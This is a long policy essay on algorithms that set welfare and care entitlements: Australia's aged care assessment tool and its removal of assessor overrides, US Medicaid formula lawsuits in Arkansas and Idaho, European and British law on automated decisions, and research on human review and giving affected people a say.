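An assessor interviews older Australians who apply for government-funded help at home. The interview can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and an algorithm calculates the person's level of funding from the answers. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had no power to change that level, even if they think it is wrong.

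The money comes from Support at Home, which replaced Home Care Packages on that date. It has eight classes, each with a quarterly budget for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, in *Support at Home program* (2026), promises applicants that "the more care you need, the higher your classification will be". When the programme began, yearly budgets ranged from about A$11,000 in class 1 to A$78,000 in class 8, so someone placed one class too low can lose thousands of dollars a year.

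### From the interview to a class

Assessors record the interview in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. The government introduced it in July 2024, according to *New tool to improve aged care assessments* by Wells, the aged care minister at the time. The ban on changing its results came 16 months later.

Elsie, an invented applicant, is 84 and lives alone in a suburb of Melbourne. She has early dementia and is unsteady on her feet. Her assessor works through 13 sections of questions about things such as her health, social support and home, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work*. The assessor can add any of 11 standard clinical tests, such as those for memory, mobility or depression. In the roughly 24% of assessments done by phone, the assessor cannot see how the applicant gets out of a chair.

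Elsie says she has stopped showering because she once fell and lay on the bathroom floor until morning. The assessor picks the coded answer about washing that fits best and types the story into a free text box. The algorithm uses only the coded answer. At a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026, covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the health official Julia Atkinson said it was "not practical" to feed the free text into the algorithm. She said the text helps the assessor write a support plan, which sets out the services an applicant could use. Elsie's story can therefore affect how she spends her budget, but it can't increase the amount she gets.

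A language model could read such notes, but the department would then have to explain how a sentence about, for example, a bathroom floor had changed someone's budget.

The algorithm works in three steps, according to *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. It starts with what Elsie can do for herself. Then it considers how far her existing help meets her needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make her situation more complicated than that of someone with similar abilities and help.

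The middle step rests on an easily overlooked judgement that help from family should count as meeting a person's needs. If a daughter cooked for Elsie every evening, Elsie would have fewer unmet needs and could end up in a lower class than an equally frail neighbour with no family nearby. That makes sense if the funding is meant to fill gaps in care. It also means the government saves money for as long as the daughter keeps cooking, whether or not she wants to.

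The last step was the hardest for outsiders to check. In October 2025 an official wrote that the Aged Care Rules, the legal instrument that defines the classes, set out the first two steps but not the regression equations behind the third. The rules for nursing homes, on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), follow the same approach, and a resident can read the class definitions and still not know which class is hers. For example, a resident who can move about only with help and has "higher cognitive ability" belongs in class 4 if she has no "significant compounding factors" and in class 5 if she has some.

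Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists the tool is a rules-based algorithm, not artificial intelligence, but the distinction makes little difference to Elsie. The third step uses regression, like the Indonesian poverty formula, so how the Australian algorithm defines need depends on what its equations predict. If they predicted the services that similar people received in the past, for example, they would treat past shortages of care as a lack of need.

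Finally, an assessment delegate makes the legal decision. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked at the April hearing what delegates were for if they couldn't change the result. Atkinson called them "a point of check and balance". They confirm that the assessor has filled in the tool properly and that the answers describe the person accurately. A delegate who finds a mistake can request a correction within 42 days. If the answers are right, the delegate has to approve the resulting class, even if they think it is wrong.

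### Five points for an urgent place

A separate algorithm decides how soon Elsie gets her money. The original version of the Aged Care Rules gives points for six circumstances:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Needs urgent access to home support | 2 |
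| Has waited more than six months and lives in a small rural town or a remote area | 1 |

Someone with five or more points is in the urgent category. Four points is high priority, two or three is medium, and anything less is standard.

Elsie gets one point for living alone and one for her dementia, which makes her medium priority. If the assessment also finds that she needs help urgently, she has four points and is high priority, but still not in the urgent category. As a Melbourne homeowner who isn't Indigenous, she could reach that category only if she were at risk of losing her home. A year on the waiting list wouldn't help, because waiting earns points only for people in rural areas.

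The table treats some very sick people worse. Suppose a 70-year-old man with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement, is losing the use of his hands within months. His mind is clear and he lives with his wife in Sydney. He gets two points for urgent need and nothing else, so he is medium priority, as Elsie was before anyone found her need urgent. In June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with this disease. According to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the tool had repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent such cases were, which the points table could explain.

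The points also don't depend on a person's class, so someone who needs a great deal of care can wait behind someone who needs far less.

A single point can be worth a lot of money. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025), applicants in the urgent category get their full budget at once, while others may get 60% of it at first. Someone with a budget of A$10,000 a quarter would then be A$4,000 short each quarter until the rest arrived.

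An official could defend each row of the table. People who live alone have nobody to call an ambulance, and people in remote areas have few other services. But taken together, the rows give being at risk of homelessness half the weight of an urgent need for care, and no clinical test could establish that ratio. Setting it means deciding whose needs come first. The table is at least in a public legal instrument, so anyone can add up the points and object.

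### Why the government removed override

Liao reports that early guidance had promised assessors an override. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* points out that the new assessment manual expressly forbade overrides for home care classes. The department planned to publish the manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new law took effect, and had officials phone the assessment organisations about the change.

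Assessors can still override the tool to recommend a few other things, such as a nursing home, end-of-life care or a short course of rehabilitation, but not to move someone from class 3 to class 4. In the internal papers, the answer to a question about exceptions for Indigenous applicants is "No", with a suggestion that assessors consider tests designed for the applicants' culture instead. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. Those five-year contracts are worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, so the organisations have a strong reason to comply.

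The department's main argument is that discretion was unfair. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told the April hearing that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs often got "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20% to 25% of Home Care Packages were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Pugh also said that some people had received more than they needed, and that A$4 billion in unspent funds had built up in the old programme.

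Different habits among assessors probably explain some of a difference that large. But it doesn't measure how much of the variation was unfair, because the people who apply in one place may be older or sicker than those who apply in another. To find out, the department would have to compare similar applicants across regions. The unspent money is even weaker evidence, because some of it may have belonged to people with generous packages, and some to people who couldn't find a cleaner or were saving it in case they needed more care later.

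Letting assessors overrule the algorithm would not necessarily improve decisions. Doctors' overrides did little to correct the American hospital's cost algorithm. Australian assessors also see only one applicant at a time, and being generous to that person leaves less money for others who are waiting and need it.

That is a good reason to stop individual assessors from moving their clients up the queue, but a weaker reason to stop them from correcting a class. The class is supposed to describe the applicant's own need, which the assessor has just spent hours finding out about.

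A consistent algorithm can still be inaccurate. If it underrates everyone who is afraid to shower, it makes the same mistake about all of them. The government could also have given assessors limited discretion. The software already requires a reason whenever an assessor uses the remaining override. The department could have let assessors change a person's class if they gave a reason, required a second signature, and investigated any region with an unusual number of changes.

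Banning overrides may not remove discretion. An assessor who can't change Elsie's class can still choose between two coded answers about washing, and may pick the one that shows greater need because it leads to a larger budget. An auditor can check the written reason for an override, but an exaggerated answer looks like any other. Pugh told senators that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". That is true, so it is unwise to give honest assessors a motive to exaggerate.

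### What the trials tested

Developers began building prototypes in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people and could override the algorithm's result. A three-month national trial that began in April 2023 collected 22,002 assessments of real applicants. The department has cited that figure ever since as a reason to trust the algorithm.

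The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, and its report, which the department released, was more cautious than the department. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the standard tests for incontinence or depression, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. A dataset of 22,002 people can therefore contain only a few hundred with a depression score. Assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were.

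Taylor Fry judged whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them, and advised that such systems should run this way for a period. Its review did not cover whether this system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. The trial is reasonable evidence that the questions could produce usable data, but the department needed different evidence to justify taking the final say away from people.

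The department did collect more data, and says that over 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm. Past answers can show how many people would land in each class, but not what happens to Elsie when nobody is allowed to correct her class. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials told senators nobody had consulted the public on the final algorithm. Liao reports that providers and consumer advocates had no say before the government removed assessors' ability to override the algorithm.

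The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine wrote to ministers on 1 April 2026 that the tool "insufficiently captures frailty", the leading predictor of hospital stays and death among older Australians. The society also said the tool underrates poor sight and hearing, overlooks early signs of poor nutrition and fails to screen properly for abuse. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm* reports that the department had still not met the society two months later.

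Frailty is a serious omission if the society is right, because a frail person may manage every task on the day of the interview and lose several of those abilities after one infection. An algorithm that starts from what people can do now will tend to underestimate the care they may soon need. The letter doesn't show how many people are in the wrong class as a result.

Aged Care Insite published another criticism, that each of the 11 clinical tests has an error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. The errors may compound, but they can also cancel out, and many applicants take only a few of the tests. The article's better criticism is that no study has examined how well these assessments predict which services people go on to use or what happens to them. Without such a study, it is hard to show whether the algorithm is right or wrong.

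The Inspector-General of Aged Care is an independent official who monitors the whole system. The Inspector-General's July 2026 submission, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program*, lists the tool, long waits and high co-payments among several features that delay or limit care. Each has a legitimate purpose, which for the tool is consistency, but the Inspector-General concluded that they "also operate as mechanisms for rationing access and limiting Commonwealth expenditure". Delays can push people into hospitals and nursing homes, which cost the government more than home care.

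The department openly says that funds are limited. The problem arises when a budget limit is presented to applicants as a finding about their physical condition. A government that can't afford class 6 care for everyone in class 6 could say so and pay for part of it, as it already does with interim funding. Telling Elsie she is in class 4 would hide the shortage, much as the United Nations' stricter counting rules removed some needy people from the totals.

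### What the review figures can show

An applicant who disagrees with their assigned class has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Officials gave figures at the April hearing, and Liao reports later figures.

| | 1 April 2026 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests since 1 November 2025 | About 800 | 989 |
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | Not given | 92 |
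| Request withdrawn | Not given | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | Not given | 102 |

By April, reviewers had changed the decision in 13% of finalised cases, and by June in 22%. But more than half of the cases finalised by June had ended because the applicant withdrew or had no standing to request a review. In the 224 cases where reviewers either affirmed or changed the decision, they changed 59%.

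Pugh told senators in June that assessors had completed 212,549 assessments since November and that only 0.5% of applicants had requested a review. He took this as a sign that the system was working, but it is better evidence of how rarely people ask for a review. Applicants are old, many are ill, and some have dementia. To object, they have to understand the letter, suspect a mistake and write to the department within four weeks. Someone who has waited months for any help may well accept what they are offered.

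Even so, requests have risen sharply. The department received 170 in all of 2024–25, under the previous system, and 989 in about seven months under the new one, roughly ten times as many a month. That shows much more dissatisfaction, some of which may come from publicity about the algorithm.

Neither the 59% nor the 0.5% measures how accurate the algorithm is. People who request a review are more likely than others to have a strong case, so their results are weak evidence about the other 99.5%. Reviewers may also change a class because an assessor recorded a wrong answer, rather than because the algorithm was at fault. The department interprets the legal criteria as allowing only the class the tool produces. A reviewer who follows that interpretation can affirm a class that suits the applicant badly, as long as the answers were correct.

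A proper test would have experienced clinicians judge the needs of a few thousand randomly chosen applicants without seeing the algorithm's results. Researchers could then compare the clinicians' judgments with those results and follow the applicants for a year to see who ended up in hospital or a nursing home. The test would also show whether the clinicians agreed with one another, so the department could use it to prove its strongest point.

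### A year of objections

Politicians took up the complaints soon after the new system began. On 9 February 2026, Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The phrase refers to Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients and led to a royal commission. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, made the same comparison because clinical assessors can't overrule the algorithm.

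The comparison with Robodebt is partly unfair. As Healthed points out, Robodebt sent out notices without anyone looking at the individual case, whereas an assessor talks to every applicant for home care. But that conversation can protect an applicant only through the answers the assessor records, because the assessor cannot change the result the algorithm produces from them.

Rae said in March that the tool was "doing a good job". In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible review. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

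The government made concessions in stages. In June it announced the pathway for motor neurone disease and said it would spend A$18.1 million on reviewing and refining the algorithms. It later added an escalation process for complex cases in which the class doesn't seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can now change what goes into the system in these cases, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports people in disputes about their care, called the process "a sensible approach" but wanted it to involve independent advocates and include a clear way to appeal.

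Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill that went much further. It would let qualified assessors change a result that was wrong in their clinical judgement. Decision notices would have to explain how the department had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm's result was wrong could ask for a new assessment.

The explanation may be the most useful part, because Elsie can hardly dispute her class if she doesn't know which answer about washing the assessor recorded. Giving assessors a general power to vary results would also help her, but it would bring back some of the regional differences that worried the department unless someone monitored how they used it.

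The Senate passed the bill in July 2026 against the government's wishes, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens Call on Labor to scrap broken aged care assessment tool* (2026). The Greens, who co-sponsored the bill, said an investigation by the television programme *Four Corners* had revealed a tool "designed to under-assess need and priority". Accusing the government of deliberate under-assessment is much more serious than calling the tool inaccurate, and a party's press release is poor evidence for it. A bill also needs the approval of the House of Representatives, and in October 2026 assessors still could not replace the algorithm's results.

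### The Ombudsman's findings

On 6 October 2026 the department published information about the classification algorithm. A year earlier, one of its officials had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official was right that regression equations are easy to inspect, but outside experts need access to the equations to do so.

The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors couldn't change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information didn't adequately explain how answers produced results. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The Ombudsman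 welcomed the October release but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

The Ombudsman also found that the department hadn't complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to give people affected by automated decisions plain-language explanations and a way to seek review, and to make the business rules and algorithms public. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

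The investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so the report doesn't prove that the algorithm underrates older people. Its criticism is about who had the power to change a result and how results were explained. That criticism would hold even if nearly every classification were right, because nobody could correct the few that were wrong. The Ombudsman did weaken the department's main evidence of accuracy by noting that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

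The report recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the classes and priority categories, and plans to publish the review's report in the first half of 2027.

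The word "exceptional" could exclude many of the people who need the new route. Elsie's situation is not exceptional, since many applicants are in their eighties, alone and beginning to lose their memory. If her class is too low, it is probably for the ordinary reason that no coded answer fits what she told the assessor. Rules for rare cases would suit the man with motor neurone disease better than they would suit her.

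### Disability support may go the same way

Australia also plans to change how it assesses people for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. The new assessments will use a structured interview called I-CAN (Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs). Healthed considers these reforms a closer parallel to the aged care tool than Robodebt is, because they too appear to turn disability into numbers and apply weights that the public hasn't seen.

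A support needs interview can establish that a man needs help to eat, dress and leave the house, but it can't by itself establish how much money he should get. Someone has to decide how much weight to give company relative to physical care, and how to account for needs that make each other worse. In home care, the classes and their budgets reflect those decisions. A disability budget needs some equivalent, whether a formula, a table or a planner's judgement.

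Disabled people therefore have reason to ask what a review will be able to change, as well as whether they will get one. If a tribunal can only order another interview, it can correct a mistake in the record, such as an assessor writing that a man dresses himself when he doesn't. But if the record is correct and the formula gives him too little money, he would give the same answers at the second interview and get the same budget.

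## Contesting a score in Arkansas, Idaho and Europe

Someone who thinks a score is wrong may be objecting to any of four things, and a review that can correct one may have no power over the others. Marlene, an invented woman in Arkansas, has cerebral palsy and diabetes. An algorithm has cut the state-funded help she gets at home from 42 hours a week to 28. She might dispute:

- the facts recorded, because the nurse entered that she can feed herself and she can't
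- the working of the formula, because the software ignores her diabetes although its designers meant to count it
- the definition of need, because the software counts washing, dressing and eating but not leaving the flat
- the size of the budget, because the state agrees about everything she needs and pays for two-thirds of it

A reviewer with Marlene's file can correct the mistake about eating. To find the error in how the software handles diabetes, a reviewer needs access to the software and probably the files of other people with diabetes. Only the people who write the rules can decide that leaving the flat counts, and only the legislature can provide more money.

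### Care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, a nurse visited each disabled person in Arkansas's home care programme and judged how many hours of help they needed. After that, nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm decided the hours by sorting people into tiers called Resource Utilization Groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Colin Lecher reports in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018) that the calculation used about 60 symptoms, illnesses and other descriptions. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition hadn't improved.

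Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, sued along with other recipients. They alleged that the change had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, Justia's summary of the state Supreme Court's 2017 ruling.

The lawsuit revealed mistakes that no recipient could have found alone. Lecher reports that the software company had installed a version of the algorithm that omitted problems caused by diabetes. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

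The state lost on a different point. Arkansas law requires an agency to announce a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. The trial judge found that the state had probably not done this properly, because its notice hadn't made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. He temporarily stopped the cuts, and the Supreme Court upheld his order. In 2018 he struck down the rule.

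The Supreme Court also held that the plaintiffs didn't have to use the agency's appeals process before suing. This matters for complaints about a formula because an agency hearing determines whether staff applied the rule correctly to one person. If they did, the person loses even if the rule is bad.

The ruling about public notice mattered because the comment period is when disabled people can argue about what the hours are for, and the state had in effect skipped that argument. The state could still adopt another algorithm as long as it announced it properly.

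### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's dispute began earlier and focused more closely on the formula. The state's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for support. An assessor recorded what each person could do, and a "budget tool" used the record to calculate the amount. From July 2011 the state sent notices of budget reductions, according to Midpage's summary of *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2014).

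When people asked how the state had calculated the cuts, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represented them. Twelve people sued in 2012. The court stopped the cuts and ordered the state to publish its formulas, and a federal appeals court upheld that in 2015.

The notices listed factors that might have affected a participant's budget without identifying which ones had. Judge B. Lynn Winmill wrote that this "lack of specificity runs afoul of due process" and extended his order to everyone in the programme, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

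Once the plaintiffs' experts could examine the formula, they found that it rested on poor data. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer, described the flaws in a 2017 interview with the ACLU's Jay Stanley, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case*. The state had built the formula from historical records, but had to throw out about two-thirds of them because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense. It also used the formula even though its own tests had shown unexplained differences between regions. Eppink was not a neutral source, but the judge also found the tool unreliable.

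The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, meaning a fair procedure, and courts treat a benefit that a person is legally entitled to as a kind of property. To decide how much procedure is fair, courts generally weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and what those safeguards would cost the government. A formula built on bad data makes mistakes more likely. In March 2016, the judge held that both the budget tool's "unreliability and arbitrary nature" and the notices violated due process, according to a later court order on GovInfo, the US government's document archive.

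The two sides settled that year, and the state agreed to develop a new system with advice from participants, their families and the ACLU. According to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, participants could also copy everything in their assessment, including the book in which the assessor marked the scores. Budget notices would explain changes better, and a new "health and safety" standard would define what someone had to show to get a higher budget.

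Replacing the formula took much longer than successfully challenging it. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* says the state agreed to finish the replacement by 2020, then received a final deadline of 2022, and still hadn't finished in 2024.

One delay arose because the state wanted to use an assessment whose publisher doesn't let Medicaid recipients see the manual. In 2023 Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that withholding the manual unconditionally, even during appeals, "defies logic". Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reports that she let the state choose between agreeing on a way to disclose the relevant information, providing independent assessors who knew the manual and could testify for participants, or finding another assessment. The state failed to persuade the court to change its ruling. The court then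 turned to a special master, an outsider who helps both sides carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. In September 2025, fourteen years after the first notices, Idaho Medicaid was still holding online updates about the assessment tool.

The early order that stopped the cuts probably mattered more to people in the programme than the final ruling, because they could not have waited fourteen years for help with washing.

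### What the judges decided

| What a person may contest | Arkansas | Idaho |
|---|---|---|
| Facts recorded | Not the main issue | The settlement gave people their full assessment records |
| Working of the formula | The lawsuit exposed coding errors, but the ruling didn't depend on them | The court ordered disclosure and found the formula arbitrary |
| Definition of need | No ruling, but the state had to consult the public before adopting a new rule | No ruling, but the settlement required a new standard and a say for participants |
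| Size of the budget | The court suspended cuts | The court suspended cuts |

Neither court decided how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy should get, or how much the state should spend. Judges are used to checking whether an agency followed its own procedure and whether its calculations make sense. They are much more reluctant to set a welfare budget, and voters might reasonably object if they did. A state that loses such a case can therefore adopt an accurate, well-explained formula that gives people less.

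### Scores under European data law

In the European Union, a person can ask for a human decision without first showing that a formula is arbitrary. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of benefits clearly qualifies. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Legal authorisation is the important exception for a welfare agency, because a parliament can permit automated decisions if it also provides suitable safeguards.

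The word "solely" leaves a larger gap. If an official must approve each result, the agency can argue that a person made the decision, even if the official approves nearly everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A welfare score that staff almost always follow looks similar, though the court was ruling on credit.

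In 2025, a court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a telephone company had refused a contract because of her credit rating. It held that the company that rated her had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had actually used her data. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interest against the company's. This approach would have helped in Idaho, because an agency couldn't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret, as Idaho tried to do.

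Regulators enforce Article 22, but a fine imposed years after a decision doesn't restore the care someone lost. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links the article to an €825 million fine on Uber.

### The AI Act and its later dates

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds duties for those who build or use AI systems it classes as "high-risk." These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce or withdraw them. They also include systems that set priorities for emergency services and sort patients in emergency care.

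Article 14 requires that these systems be overseen by people who can understand their limits, watch for their own tendency to trust them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow, how staff will oversee the system, and how people can complain. Article 86 entitles anyone harmed by a decision to a clear explanation of the AI's role in it and its main elements.

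None of this obliges an agency to consult the people affected. Collective consultation before use is a separate safeguard, and the law leaves it voluntary. The Act's preamble suggests that an agency could involve representatives of those people in the impact assessment where appropriate, but a ministry can describe the risks to disabled people in full without speaking to any of them.

The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A points table like the one Australia uses to decide who gets home care first would probably fall outside the Act, even though it can be as decisive as a statistical model.

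The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86 on explanations, which the amendments left unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including human oversight and impact assessments |
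| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems that were already in use or on the market before December 2027 |

A welfare ministry that installs a system in November 2027 can therefore have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design before then. The right to an explanation under Article 86 formally applies already, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A claimant who relied on the right before that date could expect the agency's lawyers to object on these grounds.

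Further delay is possible because the standards are still far from complete. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems. Until the duties apply, a refused claimant in the EU has to rely mostly on the GDPR and ordinary administrative law.

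### Britain relaxes its rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction on automated decisions. While the bill was before parliament, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, warned that it would remove the general right to meaningful human involvement except for decisions using "special category" data. That category includes health data, so many decisions about care should keep the stronger protection, but decisions about housing or income might not.

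Instead of the old restriction, people can make representations, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* noted that the bill also let ministers specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. An agency may let software decide first and bring in a person only if someone objects, which shifts the work onto the claimant.

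Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thought the law too weak. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people often don't know that AI is affecting them, and called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee also wanted human reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's output hadn't already shaped. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on that view.

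These are recommendations, and British claimants can't yet rely on them.

### What makes a review usable

A right to human review does little good if the reviewer has four minutes and only the information the software used. Crick cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded from the evidence that people often can't reliably catch the errors these policies expect them to catch, and that the policies can make a flawed system seem safe.

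In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) still think oversight reduces harm if agencies fund it. Reviewers need training, time, comprehensible information and the power to overturn a result. These requirements conflict with the usual reason for buying the software, which is to process more cases with fewer staff. They also acknowledge that research hasn't settled which form of oversight works best for benefits. Their first recommendation is to ask whether an algorithm suits the task at all. De Liban represented the recipients in the Arkansas case, so he isn't neutral, but he has unusual knowledge of how such a system fails.

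Giving reviewers more power can let them undermine the policy the software is meant to carry out. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service whose software recommends training for job seekers while local officials make the final choice. If the government wants to help people with poor prospects but officials prefer candidates who will find work quickly, the officials can undo the policy while appearing to correct the software. In the paper's experiment on a standard dataset, such decisions could change the overall results considerably even when officials could depart from only a limited number of recommendations.

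So a reviewer should be independent of the score but still know what the programme is trying to achieve.

The hardest part of contesting a decision may come well before anyone reviews the applicant's case. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied how people follow up and contest decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They found large barriers to using formal rights. People overcame these with help from charity workers and lawyers, who often stayed with a case for a long time. The researchers call this help "accompaniment", a term borrowed from global health. They also argue that agencies should take on more of the burden by preventing wrong refusals and making them easier to contest.

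The study is qualitative, so it can't measure how much a person's chance of winning rises with help. It does suggest that an online "appeal" button will be of little use to someone who can't interpret the refusal.

The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says Medicaid will now train and pay the brokers and coordinators who already arrange people's support to help those people appeal. Brokers and coordinators know the person, which is a great advantage. But because Medicaid pays them, a participant with a serious complaint about Medicaid may want help from someone else.

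American Medicaid rules generally keep existing services going if a recipient asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect. Without that protection, Marlene would have to argue her case while going without 14 hours of help a week. But if she loses, the state may be able to recover the cost of the continued services from her, which could frighten her out of appealing.

### People who never complain

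There is a good case against relying on individual review. It helps people who know how to complain, and only 0.5% of Australia's home care applicants asked for a review. If the total budget is fixed, extra support for people who complain may reduce what is left for those who don't. The agency can also correct one person's result while applying the same faulty rule to everyone else.

Twelve people started the Idaho case, but the court certified a class of all participants and applicants who go through the programme's yearly assessment. The order to stop the cuts therefore protected people who had never complained and perhaps didn't know the lawsuit existed. In Arkansas, too, the plaintiffs got rid of the rule itself.

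In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) reports that staff questioned fewer than one in a hundred of its results. The country's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified by statute what data the scheme could use. The government then abandoned it. When a public official can bring such a case, unemployed people don't have to find a lawyer themselves.

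However, collective cases have their own bias. They depend on lawyers who will work for years for people who can't pay, and they challenge what a court can recognise as unlawful, such as faulty notice, secret formulas and bad data. They mostly can't challenge a lawful, accurate formula for having a stingy definition of need, so people who object to the definition have to persuade whoever writes the rule.

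Individual complaints would also do more good if agencies used them to find errors that affect other people. If Marlene wins her appeal because the software didn't account for her diabetes, the state can search its records the same week for every other recipient with diabetes and recalculate their hours, whether or not they have complained.

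## Giving affected people a say

An appeal comes after someone has chosen what a score measures. A few organisations have let other people help make that choice. One is 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and canteens. Its volunteers deliver the food to pantries, shelters and other organisations, which hand it out.

The charity's dispatchers decided where each donation went, and each handled more than 100 on a busy day. They often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20% of them got 70% of the donations. Keeping trips short also favoured better-off neighbourhoods, where many donors are. The staff wanted software to spread the food more fairly, but weren't sure how much extra driving that was worth.

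### A vote on every donation

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) put that question to three members of the charity's staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as one) and six donors. Over a year, they built a model of each participant's views and combined the models' votes on where donations should go.

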